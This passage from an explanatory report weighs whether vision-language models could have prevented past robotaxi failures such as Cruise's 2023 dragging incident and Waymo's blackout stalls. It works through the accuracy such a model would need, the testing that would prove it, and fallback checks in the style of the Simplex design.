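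The other remedy is to keep the car still until the model responds. AESOP's planner would do something like this if staying still left every fallback available, as it usually does on a city street. On a rail crossing, waiting could use up the time the car has to escape, so the planner would need to account for how long each option will last.

Moving after a pause has its own risks. Kröger and Brettin point out that other drivers may expect the car to stay where it is, and that a damaged car may swerve into a worse position. The model would have to reassess the traffic before the car set off, because its first reading of the scene would be out of date.

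### How accurate the model would have to be

The invented numbers for a city street can illustrate the harm a wrong answer could do. In that example, one in ten collisions with pedestrians left somebody under the car, and moving at once was reasonable only if the chance that somebody was trapped there was below 1 in 10,000. Suppose a model recognizes 89 percent of the people who are trapped and wrongly reports a trapped person in 10 percent of the other collisions, the rates GPT-4 achieved for the air taxi.

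After 1,000 collisions, the model would allow 821 cars to move, and 11 of them (about 1.3 percent) would have a person underneath. That is more than 100 times the limit. To get under the limit with the same rate of false alarms, the model could miss only about one trapped person in 1,200.

Proving that by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take more than 3,500 scenes with a trapped person and no misses. The boat experiment had 40 scenes in total. Engineers would also have to repeat much of the work whenever they changed the model. A model can also give different answers to the same picture. Christensen and colleagues ran their model three times and took the majority answer.

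Researchers get around part of this by letting the model choose only from a list of maneuvers and having simple software check the result, much as in the Simplex design. If the software has correctly identified the water, the boat can't steer onto land, whatever the model chooses. But the check can fail if the software's picture of the scene is wrong. If the Cruise software had no record of a woman under the car, a check for collisions could have approved the pullover.

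That would have caused a further problem for a system like *AutoAgent0*'s, which consults the model only when its rules reject every path. With the pullover approved, the system would not have consulted the model, so the collision itself would have to trigger a query.

### What the model could have seen

A vision-language model that works from whole images does not need an object track, so it could have used the left-side camera's view of the woman's legs. It might also have drawn the right conclusion from video of her landing in front of the car, as some Cruise employees did. But it would be no better than other software at detecting what the car's body blocks from view.

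A language model would not necessarily have noticed her legs. AESOP's model reads a list from an object detector, so it would have missed them if the detector had. *AutoAgent0*'s model receives only the front camera's image, and the legs were visible from the side. Engineers would have to give the model several seconds of video from the right cameras, then test whether it recognizes a leg beside a wheel at night. It might not, since models in the boat experiments often missed small or inconspicuous signs of people.

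### Which failures it might have prevented

The table applies these conditions to four of the failures described earlier. The answers are inferences because nobody has published a test of such a system on any of these events.

| Failure | What the model could have done | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Recognized that someone might be under the car and kept it still | The car waits for the answer, and the model sees the side camera or the collision video |
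| Cruise server outages, 2022 | Chosen a stopping place that left the street clear | The model runs inside the car, and Cruise lets its cars move without a connection |
| Waymo stalls in the blackout, 2025 | Confirmed that signals were dark, so that fewer cars asked remote staff | Waymo accepts the model's answer in place of a person's |
| Waymo car passing a school bus, 2026 | Disagreed with the remote agent's wrong answer | The car stays put while the two disagree |

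The blackout is the most promising case for using a model. It would not have had to answer every request, since halving the requests cleared most of the queue in the earlier invented example. But every car would run the same model, so if it misread a certain kind of dark intersection, the whole fleet would make the same mistake there, whereas with staff, different people at least look at different cars.

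A network failure cuts the car off from any model that runs remotely. AESOP's drone sent its queries to GPT-3.5 over the internet. A robotaxi that did this would lose its ability to interpret the scene just when it lost contact with its remote staff, so such a model might not have made much difference in Cruise's 2022 outages.

In the dragging, the model would have prevented harm only if the car had waited for its output before moving, and a rule to wait for a person's decision could have done the same without a model. The model would help more with deciding what to do after the car stops. For example, it could recognize that the car is on a rail crossing, or that nobody is near a van the car has scraped and the car can move out of the lane.
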